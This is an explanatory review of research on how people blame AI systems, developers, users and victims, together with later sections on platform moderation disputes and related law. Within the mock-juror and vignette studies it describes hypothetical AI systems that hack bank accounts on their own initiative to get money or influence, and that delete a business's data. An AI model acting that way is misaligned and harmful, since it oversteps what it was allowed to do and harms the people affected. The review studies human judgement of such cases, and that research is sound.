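| Bigman and colleagues | Participants' own employer | Demands for an apology, audit and more hiring of women | No clear difference |
| Bigman and colleagues | Private company | Liability for intentional discrimination | Lower |
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | Public body | The organisation's responsibility | No lower overall, though lower for bought software than for in-house software |
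| Feier and colleagues | Another participant | Payment to the person who delegated | More lenient after failure, on weak evidence |

The deficit is clearest when people judge the act of discrimination or the intention behind it, and weaker and less consistent when they judge the organisation. This fits Malle and colleagues' account of blame for unintended harm, since people who see no prejudice in a program can still think its owner should have checked it.

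Bigman and colleagues asked participants to rate prejudice only in the software or the HR specialist. They asked about the company's own intent only in the lawsuit study, as part of the measure of liability. Their results therefore cannot distinguish between someone who thinks nobody at AeonTech wanted to exclude women and someone who suspects the executives but accepts that the program has no feelings.

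The type of organisation could also explain the Dutch result. People may hold a public body to a stricter duty of equal treatment whatever tools it uses. The Dutch tax authority had also wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm, so respondents had a real case to think of. Alon-Barkat and colleagues studied public bodies in one country and Bigman and colleagues mostly studied companies in others, so the existing data cannot separate the effect of the country from that of the type of organisation.

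An experiment could test whether software's effect differs between companies and public agencies by giving people in one country the same story about one or the other, with either software or a person making the decision. Suppose that software reduces the responsibility people assign to a company by 0.26 standard deviations and makes no difference for an agency. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 460 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 1,850 in all. They should ask every participant about outrage, responsibility and specific demands, and about the motives they attribute to the software, its developers and the executives separately. Varying whether the decision-maker was in-house or external, for humans as well as software, would show whether outsourcing has a different effect when the contractor supplies an algorithm rather than a person.

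The experiment should also vary what the executives knew. In one version, they would have tested the screening method and found no bias. In another, they would have seen that it rated women lower and kept it because it saved money, much like Knobe's chairman. If people excuse the organisation because they can find no bad motive, then in the second version they should blame it almost as much for using software as for using a human screener. If they still blamed it much less for using software, that would suggest that using a machine reduces blame even when executives knew about the bias.

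## How people divide blame among an AI system, its maker, its user and the victim

In the hiring experiments, people judged one program and one organisation. Harm from a chatbot or an AI agent (an AI system that chooses and carries out steps toward a goal with limited supervision) usually involves more parties. A developer builds the system, a deployer offers it to others, and a user gives it instructions. The victim may also have contributed, for example by ignoring a warning. If people blame the wrong party, the victim may get no compensation, and whoever could have prevented the harm has less reason to prevent similar harm in future.

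A common claim is that people who see an AI system as human-like blame the system rather than its makers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a literature review, lists this among the risks of anthropomorphism, the tendency to ascribe human qualities to nonhuman things. If people talk about a self-driving car's poor judgement, they may overlook the developers and operators. At the extreme, companies could escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent".

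For a human-like appearance to shift blame from a system's makers to the system, it must lead people to blame the system more and, as a result, the makers less. There is fairly good evidence that it increases blame for the system, but much less that it reduces blame for the makers.

### Giving the AI a name and a hobby

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested how making an AI seem more human changes whom people blame. In one experiment, 163 people read about an AI that had put high-status staff first in line for COVID-19 vaccines, or one that had censored important news. The human-like version of the vaccine story described the AI as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who enjoyed hiking and owned a dog. On a scale from 1 to 7, the human-like descriptions raised blame for the AI from 2.36 to 3.03. Blame for the company did not fall; it averaged 6.04 with the human-like descriptions and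 5.63 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In a further experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old, then divided 100% of the responsibility among five parties. When the AI was described as Tony, a guitar player who could make intentional decisions, it received 10.2% of the responsibility and the company received 23.2%. When it was described as an unnamed algorithm, it received 5.8% and the company 29.5%. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and got p-values of 0.04 for the AI's share and 0.045 for the company's. The usual two-tailed tests would roughly double both p-values, so neither difference would be significant.

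The company benefited only when people had to divide a fixed total of blame, so any extra point given to the AI had to be taken from another party. That makes the result less convincing as psychology, but it may still matter in court, because American juries often divide fault by percentage.

The wording of a news report made almost no difference to average ratings of responsibility in one study. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students one of two accounts of a chatbot called Dr. A.I. that recommended a dangerous cold cure. One account said the chatbot "made an error", and the other said the recommendation "was generated by" it. In both versions, the average rating was about 50 out of 100 for the AI and about 70 for the company.

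Petersen and Almor found differences only after taking account of how much experience people had with AI. The active wording raised the AI's responsibility among less experienced students, whereas it lowered the company's mainly among more experienced ones. If the wording had simply moved responsibility from the company to the AI, both changes should have appeared in the same people. (An earlier experiment, *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, also found that people gave an art-making system more responsibility when the description presented it as an agent and not a tool.)

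### An assistant that robs a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied what the AI did rather than how human it seemed. In their first study, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI to "generate money quickly". The AI weighed its options, decided by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and caused millions of dollars in losses. On separate scales from 0 to 100, blame averaged 78.4 for the AI and 45 for the user. Participants also thought the AI had contributed more to the outcome (80.4 compared with 42.2) and was better able to foresee it (67.9 compared with 38.1).

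Participants mentioned intent or foresight in 26% of their explanations for their answers, autonomy in 20% and a broken norm in 18%. People apply much the same considerations to human wrongdoers.

A second study, with about 160 people, compared three versions. When Brown told the AI to get the money by infiltrating the bank, participants blamed the AI less than Brown (47.4 versus 86.7 on average), reversing the first study's result. When he asked only for money, the averages were 73.7 for the AI and 49.7 for Brown, close to those in the first study. In the last version he made no request and only told the AI about his political ambitions, and it concluded that money would increase its own influence. Blame barely changed, at 73.2 for the AI and 49.4 for Brown.

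People therefore distinguished sharply between an AI that followed a criminal order and one that chose the crime, but whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no difference. They blamed Brown as much for confiding in the AI as for giving it a careless instruction. Some of the reversal may come from the wording, because the version with the criminal order also called him "a malicious user".

In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so an AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table compares the average blame a human and an AI each received for doing the same thing.

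| What the party did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out the order | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack when asked only for money | 94 | 74 |

In every role, people blamed a human more than an AI, by 20 to 40 points. The two figures in each row come from different groups of participants, and those in the third study were about seven years older on average. People put a lot of blame on an AI that decides to rob a bank, but less than on a person who makes the same decision, which is consistent with the outrage deficit in the hiring experiments.

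### When the developer enters the story

These three studies don't measure how much people blame makers, because the story has no developer. Carro and Lagnado added a developer and showed the story to 159 new participants. In the version with the criminal order, the developer had discovered in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. Blame averaged 88 for Brown, 78 for the developer and 49 for the AI.

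In the version where Brown asked only for money, the developer had not tested the system properly, and Brown went grocery shopping while the AI worked. Average blame for Brown was about 36, compared with about 50 in the earlier study without a developer, even though he had now also failed to supervise the AI. Blame for the AI was 68, compared with 74. Adding a careless developer thus reduced blame for the user, but only slightly reduced it for the AI.

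If the common claim is right, the developer should receive less blame when the AI chooses the crime. The AI received about 19 points more blame when it chose the crime than when it followed an order, but blame for the developer did not differ significantly. This is only a rough test, because the developer's own failing also differed between these versions of the story. The story also told participants exactly what the developer had done wrong, which the victim of a real incident may never find out.

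In the last study, Carro and Lagnado removed the developer and divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, blame averaged 70 for the model, 79 for the tool and 28 for Brown. He had done the same thing as before, and participants did not have to divide a fixed total. Naming more parties in the story was apparently enough to make people blame him less. A defendant could exploit this by describing the system's components in detail.

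### Taking the AI out of the verdict

A jury in the United States cannot find an AI system at fault, because it is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what people who blame the AI do when they have to blame someone else instead. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four stories about harm that nobody had intended:

- A voice clone based on a woman's TikTok videos helps a fake kidnapping succeed.
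- A man with kidney problems follows a weight-loss plan that a friend got from an AI.
- An editor gives an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI, which later discloses it.
- An AI deletes a business's data from a shared server whose manager had ignored advice to make backups.

The jurors first learned three tests of legal fault: whether a party had taken reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened without its conduct, and whether the harm was foreseeable. The experiment then had three phases. Jurors divided fault by percentage among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. They learned that the AI could not bear fault, and divided it again among the other three. Finally, they learned some of the rules that turn fault into money and divided it once more, while a calculator showed what each party would pay. (Nguyen and colleagues did not include a separate developer, since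 companies can usually settle by contract how to share such costs.)

Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check on both of their stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Jurors faulted the AI in about 40% of judgements about the manuscript, 37% about the deleted data, 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the weight-loss plan. The deployer had contributed to the harm only in the manuscript and data stories, so jurors sometimes blamed the AI even when the deployer had played a part. The AI's own output or action also did the damage most directly in those two stories.

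Some jurors reasoned the way Freire and colleagues fear. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data and did not blame the company separately, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but pointed out that the system could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

### Two measures of blame leakage

Nguyen and colleagues define blame leakage as fault moving from the AI to the victim or the user rather than to the deployer. Whether blame has leaked depends on where it should have gone. Three jurors initially divided fault for the manuscript the same way, but revised it differently once they could no longer blame the AI.

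| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 | – | – |
| If the deployer absorbs the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – | 0 | −7.9 |
| If all three shares grow in proportion | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – | 7.9 | 0 |
| One juror's revision | 10 | 55 | 35 | – | 0 | −7.9 |
| Another juror's revision | 12 | 47 | 41 | – | 8 | about 0 |
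| The remaining juror's revision | 25 | 30 | 45 | – | 25 | 17.1 |

Absolute leakage is the total change in the victim's and user's shares, (*V*₂ − *V*₁) + (*U*₂ − *U*₁), where *V*₁ and *U*₁ are their initial shares and *V*₂ and *U*₂ their final ones. The measure is based on the assumption that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share. For the juror who ended with 25, 30 and 45, absolute leakage is 15 + 10 = 25 points. This is more than the AI's original 15 points because the deployer's share also fell.

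Under proportional leakage, everyone else's expected share instead grows by the same factor, so that the total is 100 again. If the AI's share was *a*, that factor is 100/(100 − *a*), or about 1.18 when *a* is 15. The victim's expected share is then 11.8 and the user's is 41.2. Leakage is whatever they receive above those shares, which for the same juror is (25 − 11.8) + (45 − 41.2), or about 17 points.

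Blame leaked much more often by the absolute measure than by the proportional one. A judgement is one juror's verdict on one story, and Nguyen and colleagues ignored deviations of up to one point or a tenth of the AI's share, whichever was larger. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%). It went only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). This measure excludes two judgements that had put all the fault on the AI, because they left nothing to rescale.

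The gap arises because a juror who keeps everyone's relative fault the same will usually still increase the victim's and user's shares. Only the absolute measure counts that increase as leakage. The 73% is therefore how often the deployer failed to take over the AI's full share, and the 27% is how often people shifted blame towards the victim or user by more than the original shares would predict.

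American law has precedents for both assumptions. An employer is generally liable for an employee's fault, so in *Spencer v. Johnson* a Pennsylvania court added the employee's 19% share of the fault to the employer's 45%. When a party cannot pay, courts usually divide its share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. In a Californian case, two solvent parties with 10% and 40% of the fault ended up with 20% and 80% of the cost.

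The 27% is better evidence of a bias against victims and users, because the 73% depends on the view that the deployer ought to pay for everything the AI did. Both percentages may also make the bias seem more common than it is. In most of the 389 judgements, jurors never blamed the AI, and proportional leakage occurred in only about 7% of the total. Some of this leakage may be jurors simply changing their minds, since the experiment had no group that repeated the task without learning that the AI could not be at fault.

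### Blame without a mind

If anthropomorphism explained why jurors blamed the AI, those who saw more of a mind in AI should have blamed it more. At the end of the experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked jurors to rate the AI systems they used in daily life on Gray and colleagues' two dimensions of mind perception, agency (planning and self-control) and experience (pain and pleasure). Blame for the AI correlated at 0.12 with agency and at 0.11 with experience. Both confidence intervals included zero, and their upper ends were 0.25 and 0.26.

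Crude measurement could hide a stronger relationship. Two thirds of jurors rated AI at zero on both questions about experience, which left little variation to correlate with anything. The agency ratings had a reliability of 0.60, and the standard correction for that (dividing by the square root of 0.60) raises the correlation only from 0.12 to about 0.15.

Joo found a stronger link in a study of 180 people who judged scenarios based on real incidents. The responsibility they assigned to the AI correlated at 0.36 with its perceived agency and at 0.39 with its perceived experience. However, Joo asked about the particular AI in each story, whereas Nguyen and colleagues asked about AI in everyday use. People may think their own chatbot has no mind and still believe that an AI in a story chose to delete the files. Blaming an AI may also lead people to rate it as more capable of deciding.

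Making a particular AI seem more human can increase the blame people assign to it. But many people blame AI systems without any general belief that they have minds, so removing human names and voices would probably not stop them. Some of Nguyen and colleagues' jurors asked whether the AI had taken reasonable care, as they would of a company. They applied this test even though software should not be eligible for blame on Malle and colleagues' account.

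Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that how much people blame a robot does not depend only on whether they ascribe a guilty state of mind to it. They gave 513 Americans a story about "Jarvis", who used a fertiliser that polluted groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In half the versions people fell ill, and in the other half heavy rain diluted the chemical and nobody was hurt.

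Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered far more than whether Jarvis was a robot, an employee or a company. Participants blamed the company about as much as the employee. They were generally as willing to say that the robot "knew" as that the employee or the company did, and they did not especially prefer the more cautious phrase "had information" for the robot. Yet when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They even blamed a robot that knew about the pollution slightly less when it caused illness than when it caused none (p = 0.047).

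Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. If so, people would blame machines less when the harm is most serious, contrary to the common claim. But the experiment asked participants only about Jarvis's blame, so it cannot show whether they were looking for someone else to blame.

Other research suggests that people may blame the user. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants who discussed stories of misbehaving AI criticised the person talking to it in every scenario, often for not understanding its limits. "You can always just walk away," one said. Others, including some who never used AI, blamed the programmer. Nguyen and colleagues relate leakage to Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes too much of the blame when an automated system fails.

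Companies can shift blame away from themselves without making their products seem human. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) reports that people who judged manipulative chatbots variously held the company, the model and the users responsible, whereas earlier research on manipulative websites had found that users overwhelmingly blamed the company or its designers. One participant said that a disclaimer put the company "in a grey area". A warning that the system makes mistakes can be useful to users, but it can also make the next mistake look like their fault for relying on the system.

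### Punishing something that owns nothing

Freire and colleagues also worry that people will call for AI systems to be punished, for example by deleting a "rogue" chatbot, and so overlook the humans in control. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked 3,315 Americans about harm caused by an AI program, a robot or a person in medicine and war. On a scale from 0 to 3, the wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the person. Participants saw the machines as barely aware of what they had done (0.54, compared with 1.92 for the person).

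Respondents expected little from punishing a machine. On a scale from −2 to 2, they doubted that punishment would deter the machine (−0.75) or give it what it deserved (−0.89). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), without which a machine could not compensate anyone. Reform was the only purpose they thought punishment might serve (0.55), perhaps because they imagined reprogramming. But those who expected reform were no more eager than others to punish (a correlation of −0.02).

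People may therefore want to punish a machine partly to say that something wrong happened. But participants also thought that manufacturers, supervisors and others connected with the machine deserved punishment. Lima and colleagues conclude that the law should spread liability among everyone involved in deploying these systems. As a starting point, they suggest joint and several liability, under which the victim can recover the whole amount from any one of those parties.

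### What short stories leave out

All these experiments used vignettes, short fictional accounts that present as fact what a real investigation would have to establish. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", so they didn't have to work out who chose the crime. In a real case, a bank's lawyers would have to reconstruct this from logs, and the developer and the user would each have reason to describe the AI's freedom in the way that suited them.

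Vignettes also leave out much that influences real verdicts. Online mock jurors don't deliberate together, hear witnesses or meet anyone who was hurt, and nobody pays the damages they award. The samples came mostly from the United States and Britain. Carro and Lagnado used the same bank robbery scenario throughout, and people might judge bad medical advice differently.

Joo's experiments suggest that the response scale can also affect how people assign blame. If people rate each party on a separate scale, they can blame everyone heavily, so the ratings may miss a shift in blame that would appear if people had to choose. Dividing blame by percentage forces that choice, because blaming one party more means blaming another less, and so may produce a shift that nobody intended. A better experiment would randomly vary how human the AI seems, use both scales, and keep the developer's conduct the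 same in every version.

### Who pays for the AI's share

Leakage can cost a victim money even if every juror is sincere. Suppose the loss was $100,000 in the case of the juror who ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user. Under comparative negligence, the court deducts the victim's 25%, which leaves $75,000. Under proportionate liability, the deployer owes $30,000 of that and the user owes $45,000. If the user has no money, the victim gets only $30,000. The deployer would have owed $55,000 if it had absorbed the AI's share.

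Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a single harm. In the example, the victim could then collect the whole $75,000 from the deployer. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for toxic spills. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the rule could burden small companies but think the incentive to prevent harm justifies that burden.

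The proposal deals with blame that shifts to the user but not to the victim. The victim in the example could have recovered $90,000 with a 10% share of the blame, and joint and several liability does not restore the $15,000 the victim lost when that share grew. Blame shifted to the victim alone in 24% of the judgements that had blamed the AI.

A sympathetic jury might also invent a little fault for an innocent deployer so that the victim could collect. The experiment's third phase tested for this using four rules under which a small change in fault causes a large change in payment. Jurors who had learned one of these rules moved across its threshold in 10 of 258 judgements, compared with 3 of 131 for jurors who had not. The rules increased the share of outcomes that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 7.6. Jurors who crossed a threshold and explained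 their verdict usually gave new reasons, and none acknowledged the rule or its effect on the payment. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly the level that made it liable for the full damages, citing an assumption about the deployer's assurances that was not in the story.

Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that jurors would rarely abuse joint and several liability. But the estimate for that rule alone was 0.6 points, with an interval from −6.4 to 7.5, so a moderate effect remains possible. They also did not tell jurors whether the user could pay. Real courts often keep this from juries too, but jurors who guess that the user cannot pay would have more reason to find the company partly at fault.

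Treating the AI like the deployer's employee would protect the victim from both kinds of leakage, because the deployer would take over the AI's share. Courts would first have to ask juries how much fault lay with the AI, a question that current verdict forms do not include. The rule might also be too harsh on deployers when misuse is deliberate. When Brown ordered the hacking, people still gave the AI 47 points of blame, and it is not obvious that the deployer should pay for all of that.

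Strict product liability avoids some of these difficulties, because victims do not have to prove that the company was careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, will apply to products released from 9 December 2026, and lets victims hold several liable companies jointly and severally responsible. From January 2027, Colorado courts will instead divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame, in discrimination cases where automated systems influenced important decisions. A jury that blames the software itself will still have to decide which of the two should be held responsible.

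## How suspicions about motive become public demands on platforms

A user who thinks a platform buried her post is more likely to tell her followers than to sue. If enough of them agree, a journalist may report the complaint and a politician may promise to act. By then the complaint usually includes an explanation, which affects what people ask for. Someone who thinks the owner ordered the suppression will want the owner stopped or replaced, while someone who suspects a ranking rule will want to see the rule.

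Politicians who accuse platforms of political censorship have a receptive audience. In a February 2024 Pew Research Center survey of about 10,000 American adults, 83% thought it likely that social media sites intentionally censor political viewpoints they find objectionable, up from 77% in 2022. The figure was 93% among Republicans and 74% among Democrats. Platforms openly remove some political speech under their rules on hate speech or false claims about elections, so a respondent thinking only of those rules would not be mistaken.

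### From one message to a state review

On 26 January 2026, four days after TikTok announced the sale of its American business, California Governor Gavin Newsom said he was opening a review of the platform. The Washington Examiner's *Newsom spearheads investigation into TikTok for alleged suppression of anti-Trump content* traces the review to a user who ran into TikTok's community guidelines when she tried to use the word "Epstein". Senator Chris Murphy and the singer Billie Eilish complained that week about how TikTok treated posts on Trump and on shootings by immigration agents.

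The claim became broader as it spread. According to JURIST's *California governor announces investigation into TikTok over reports of content suppression*, Newsom was responding to a post which said that TikTok no longer allowed any mention of Epstein. He then announced a review of whether TikTok was suppressing criticism of President Trump. A faulty filter could explain the user's experience. The post was false as a general statement, since some messages containing the name still went through. Newsom went further by alleging a political motive, which nobody could have established from a warning on a screen.

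Newsom asked the California Department of Justice to determine whether TikTok's moderation practices had violated state law (Reuters, *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism*, 2026). TikTok blamed the data-centre outage, which outside data largely supported. No outcome of the review appears to have been published. Whether TikTok broke the law could depend heavily on the cause. If it was a faulty filter, the state might reasonably want proof of a repair and a correction to affected users. If it was an order from the new owners, the state would first have to find a law that forbids a private company to favour a politician.

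Even so, it was sensible to demand a review, because a state can often compel a company to hand over records that outside researchers cannot see. Newsom could have asked for the records without saying what he expected to find.

### A federal call for grievances

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and antitrust agency, started from the opposite political suspicion. In February 2025, its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, invited people to describe how platforms had banned them, shadowbanned them or cut off their income. The *Request for Public Comment Regarding Technology Platform Censorship* asked what had motivated platforms' decisions, and listed as possible motives pressure from advertisers, pressure from US or foreign governments, and the private interests of employees or executives. It also asked whether platforms had followed their own published policies.

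A user may be able to answer the question about policies by comparing a removed post with the rules. She is unlikely to know the platform's motive for removing it unless she worked there. The FTC also invited current and former employees to comment.

The FTC received more than 3,000 comments. The Daily Signal's *FTC Comments Accuse Big Tech of Widespread Censorship* quotes Gary Franchi, who runs the Next News Network and wrote that "a sudden algorithm change" in 2017 had cut the network's visibility by about 80%. Franchi is in the same position as the user with the tax post. He has much more at stake, but the drop has just as many possible explanations.

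Renée DiResta, a researcher who studies online manipulation, objected that Ferguson had asked how platforms censor people and not whether they do. As DiResta, in *A Comment on the Comment Call*, points out, anyone could write that an Instagram account wasn't growing because of a shadowban, and no evidence was required. The call also had no comparison group. Three thousand complaints cannot show that platforms treat conservatives worse unless someone knows how many conservatives and progressives posted similar things without being penalised. (DiResta adds that the FTC itself withheld some comments, among them a complaint that TikTok had moderated its author for swearing.)

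DiResta also checked the popular claim that the platforms colluded to ban the theory that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory. She found from the companies' archived policies that only Meta had banned the theory outright, from February 2021 until it reversed the decision that May. YouTube had no policy on it, and neither Twitter nor TikTok had a specific rule about it. Antitrust law would be a natural remedy for collusion, but it can do little about one company's bad decision.

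### What followed the inquiry

Much of the enforcement that followed targeted companies that do not rank users' posts. *Censorship-by-Proxy*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, gives a critic's account of it. In May 2025 the FTC demanded documents from Media Matters, which had reported that advertisements on X appeared beside pro-Hitler posts, and from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. When the FTC approved a merger of two advertising groups, it barred the merged firm from steering clients' spending according to publishers' political views. In April 2026 it sued several large advertising agencies, accusing them of conspiring against platforms. A federal court had dismissed a similar lawsuit by X three weeks earlier.

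The theory behind this is that advertisers pushed platforms into censorship. It is plausible, since a company may well raise the penalty on unpopular posts to keep advertisers happy. But ICLE argues that the FTC was using government power to change private editorial choices, and a district court found that the FTC's demand to Media Matters plainly violated the First Amendment. The FTC dropped both investigations in spring 2026, after obtaining a commitment from advertising agencies to stop using NewsGuard. Franchi would not learn from any of this what happened in 2017.

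The FTC later moved to a theory that does not depend on motive. According to *FTC Probing YouTube Over Social Media Policies* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal, the agency was preparing a possible lawsuit in August 2026 over whether YouTube had broken its published rules when it banned accounts or demoted videos. "Whatever your policies are, you have to follow them," Ferguson said that month. Under American consumer law, a company can deceive its customers without meaning to, so the agency would not have to show that anyone at YouTube disliked conservatives. At that point it had not accused the company of wrongdoing, and some of its staff disagreed with bringing the case.

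Similar claims have failed in court. MediaPost's *FTC Mulls Crackdown On YouTube Content Moderation* reports that Joseph Mercola, a doctor and vaccine critic, sued YouTube for removing his channel and lost because the terms of service let the company take down anything it reasonably believed to be harmful. Prager University, a conservative media group, argued that YouTube had falsely advertised itself as a place where everyone has a voice, but the appeals court called such statements too vague to be false. A rule against broken promises also encourages companies to promise less. A platform that replaced its detailed policies with a right to remove whatever it liked would be safer from the FTC, but its users would know less about what it was doing.

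The suspicion has since extended to chatbots. According to Techdirt, a technology blog fiercely critical of Ferguson, the FTC spent July 2026 collecting comments on a draft policy about the accuracy of AI systems. The blog expects the FTC to use the policy against answers the agency considers "woke".

### Laws against viewpoint bias

Texas and Florida had already passed laws in response to the accusation. According to FIRE's *Moody v. NetChoice*, Florida passed its law in May 2021 to address claims that platforms moderated posts according to their politics. It barred platforms from removing certain users and required platforms to justify their decisions. The Texas law barred platforms with at least 50 million monthly users from moderating posts based on viewpoint. It also required them to let users appeal and to respond to complaints within 14 business days.

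In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts, which had not examined everything the laws might cover. But a majority explained why Texas's law would probably fail when applied to main feeds such as Facebook's. It reasoned that a company that compiles other people's posts according to its own standards is making editorial choices, as a newspaper does, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve its preferred "ideological balance". The Court made no finding about whether the platforms were biased, but Texas's remedy would probably have been unconstitutional even if they were.

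If an investigator proved that executives deliberately ranked conservative posts lower because they disliked what the posts said, that would confirm the suspicion, but under the decision it would also help the company show that it had exercised editorial judgement. The majority expressly did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without any content standards of the company's own. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether moderation by an AI tool would have the same protection if no person had chosen the viewpoint it disfavoured. A platform may therefore want to tell the public that nobody meant anything by a ranking, but tell a court that the ranking expresses the company's views.

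Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law* reports that a federal judge declined to block a California law restricting personalised feeds, because the companies had not shown that it infringed their right to free speech.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Acting on suspected motives can produce remedies for the wrong problem. If readers hide political posts and the formula penalises whatever they hide, a new owner with no political bias will get the same result by running the same formula. A ban on viewpoint discrimination might not help either, because the formula has no term for viewpoint. The user with the tax post would do better to ask how heavily the platform penalises hidden posts and how changing the penalty affects posts on each subject, although few politicians would campaign for that information.

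Accusations of bias can also lead a platform to treat users unequally. In August 2020, NBC News reported from leaked internal discussions that Facebook had relaxed its misinformation rules for some conservative pages, including Breitbart's, because it was sensitive to claims of bias. If so, Facebook had broken its rules in favor of the side it was accused of hurting, and anyone who looked only for hostility to conservatives would have missed it.

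Motive sometimes determines the right remedy. Twitter's engineers multiplied the score of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000, and rewriting the general ranking rules would not have corrected the posts' prominence while that exception remained. An investigation that rules out intent from the start can therefore miss the cause, just as one that assumes a conspiracy can.

### The suspect's dividend

In Good Authority, Guinaudeau and his colleagues describe a more unusual objection to false accusations, the "suspect's dividend". If the public will accuse a company of pleasing the government no matter what the company does, the company may as well do it and collect the benefit. The name comes from the "liar's dividend", the advantage that dishonest people gain when the public knows that evidence can be faked.

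Suppressing posts makes the public more likely to believe that a company suppresses posts. The expected cost of suppression is that increase in probability multiplied by what the company loses if the public believes it. Suppose the company would lose $100 million, and the public would believe the accusation with probability 0.8 if it were true. If people rarely accuse innocent companies, so that they would believe a false accusation with probability 0.1, suppression has an expected cost of (0.8 − 0.1) × $100 million, or $70 million. If the probability for an innocent company rises to 0.7, the expected cost falls to $10 million. A company that stood to gain $30 million from suppression would refrain in the first case and go ahead in the second.

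False accusations matter here only if they raise *i* more than *g*. They might instead lead journalists and researchers to examine the company more closely, which could raise *g* and lower *i*. The size of *c* matters too. Americans deleted TikTok much more often in the days after the January 2026 accusations, yet its daily users rose slightly. If the public punishes companies this lightly, they never had much to gain from being innocent, and false accusations cannot have reduced that gain by much.

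Good Authority offers the dividend as an argument, without evidence. The closest support comes from research on punishment. In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (2012), Matteo Rizzolli and Luca Stanca let people in a laboratory steal from one another, and varied how often the guilty escaped punishment and how often the innocent received it. Both errors increased stealing, and punishing the innocent increased it more. So the mechanism can work when people know the odds and the same penalty applies to everyone. The odds are less simple for platforms, because a court or a leaked document can expose a guilty company but not an innocent one, so *g* and *i* remain different however cynical the public becomes.

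A direct test would check whether companies the public had wrongly accused later behaved worse than similar companies it had not accused. That would require knowing which accusations were false, and outsiders rarely know this when the alleged suppression is subtle. I would treat the dividend as a plausible risk of unknown size, which is a reason to be careful with accusations but only a weak reason to discourage complaints.

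### A wrong theory and a real problem

People can be right that a system does something even if they are wrong about why. In September 2020, a Canadian PhD student, Colin Madland, posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter. The preview, which software cropped automatically, kept showing Madland's face, even after he flipped the image. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) describes how other users then put Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a tall picture, with so much blank space between them that the preview could show only one. It showed McConnell, and still did when they swapped the two men's positions.

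This is a decent experiment because anyone could repeat it, and swapping the faces rules out a preference for the top or bottom of the picture. But the photographs in a single pair also differ in lighting, expression and background, and people are more likely to share a striking result than a dull one.

Twitter explained that the software predicted where people would look first. The company said it had found no racial or gender bias in its own tests, but it apologised and promised to investigate further. Three of its researchers, Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra, then ran the comparison on many pairs of faces. If the software treated two groups equally, it would favour each half the time. The researchers found a 4% departure from that in favour of white people over Black people, 8% in favour of women over men, and 7% in favour of white women over Black women.

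If the 4% difference means that Twitter's cropping algorithm chose the white face in 54 of every 100 pairings with a Black face, then the examples on Twitter made the bias seem far stronger than it was. Reliably telling 54% from 50% takes about 1,200 independent pairs, more than any one user would have tried. Still, users had found a bias that Twitter's earlier tests had missed. Twitter changed the feature in May 2021 without anyone having to show that an engineer preferred white faces. Ordinary photographs now appeared whole, so the person posting chose the crop again.

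Li and colleagues call such efforts user-driven audits, in which ordinary users test a system together without a central organiser. They collected 17,984 tweets from four of these audits and found that some people proposed explanations or gathered evidence, while others passed the findings on, added context or expressed anger. At least three of the four cases led to some change. Li and colleagues think spreading the word and showing outrage were especially important in getting companies and governments to respond. This makes it harder to ask users to wait for proof before they get angry, because a careful test may change nothing if nobody notices it.

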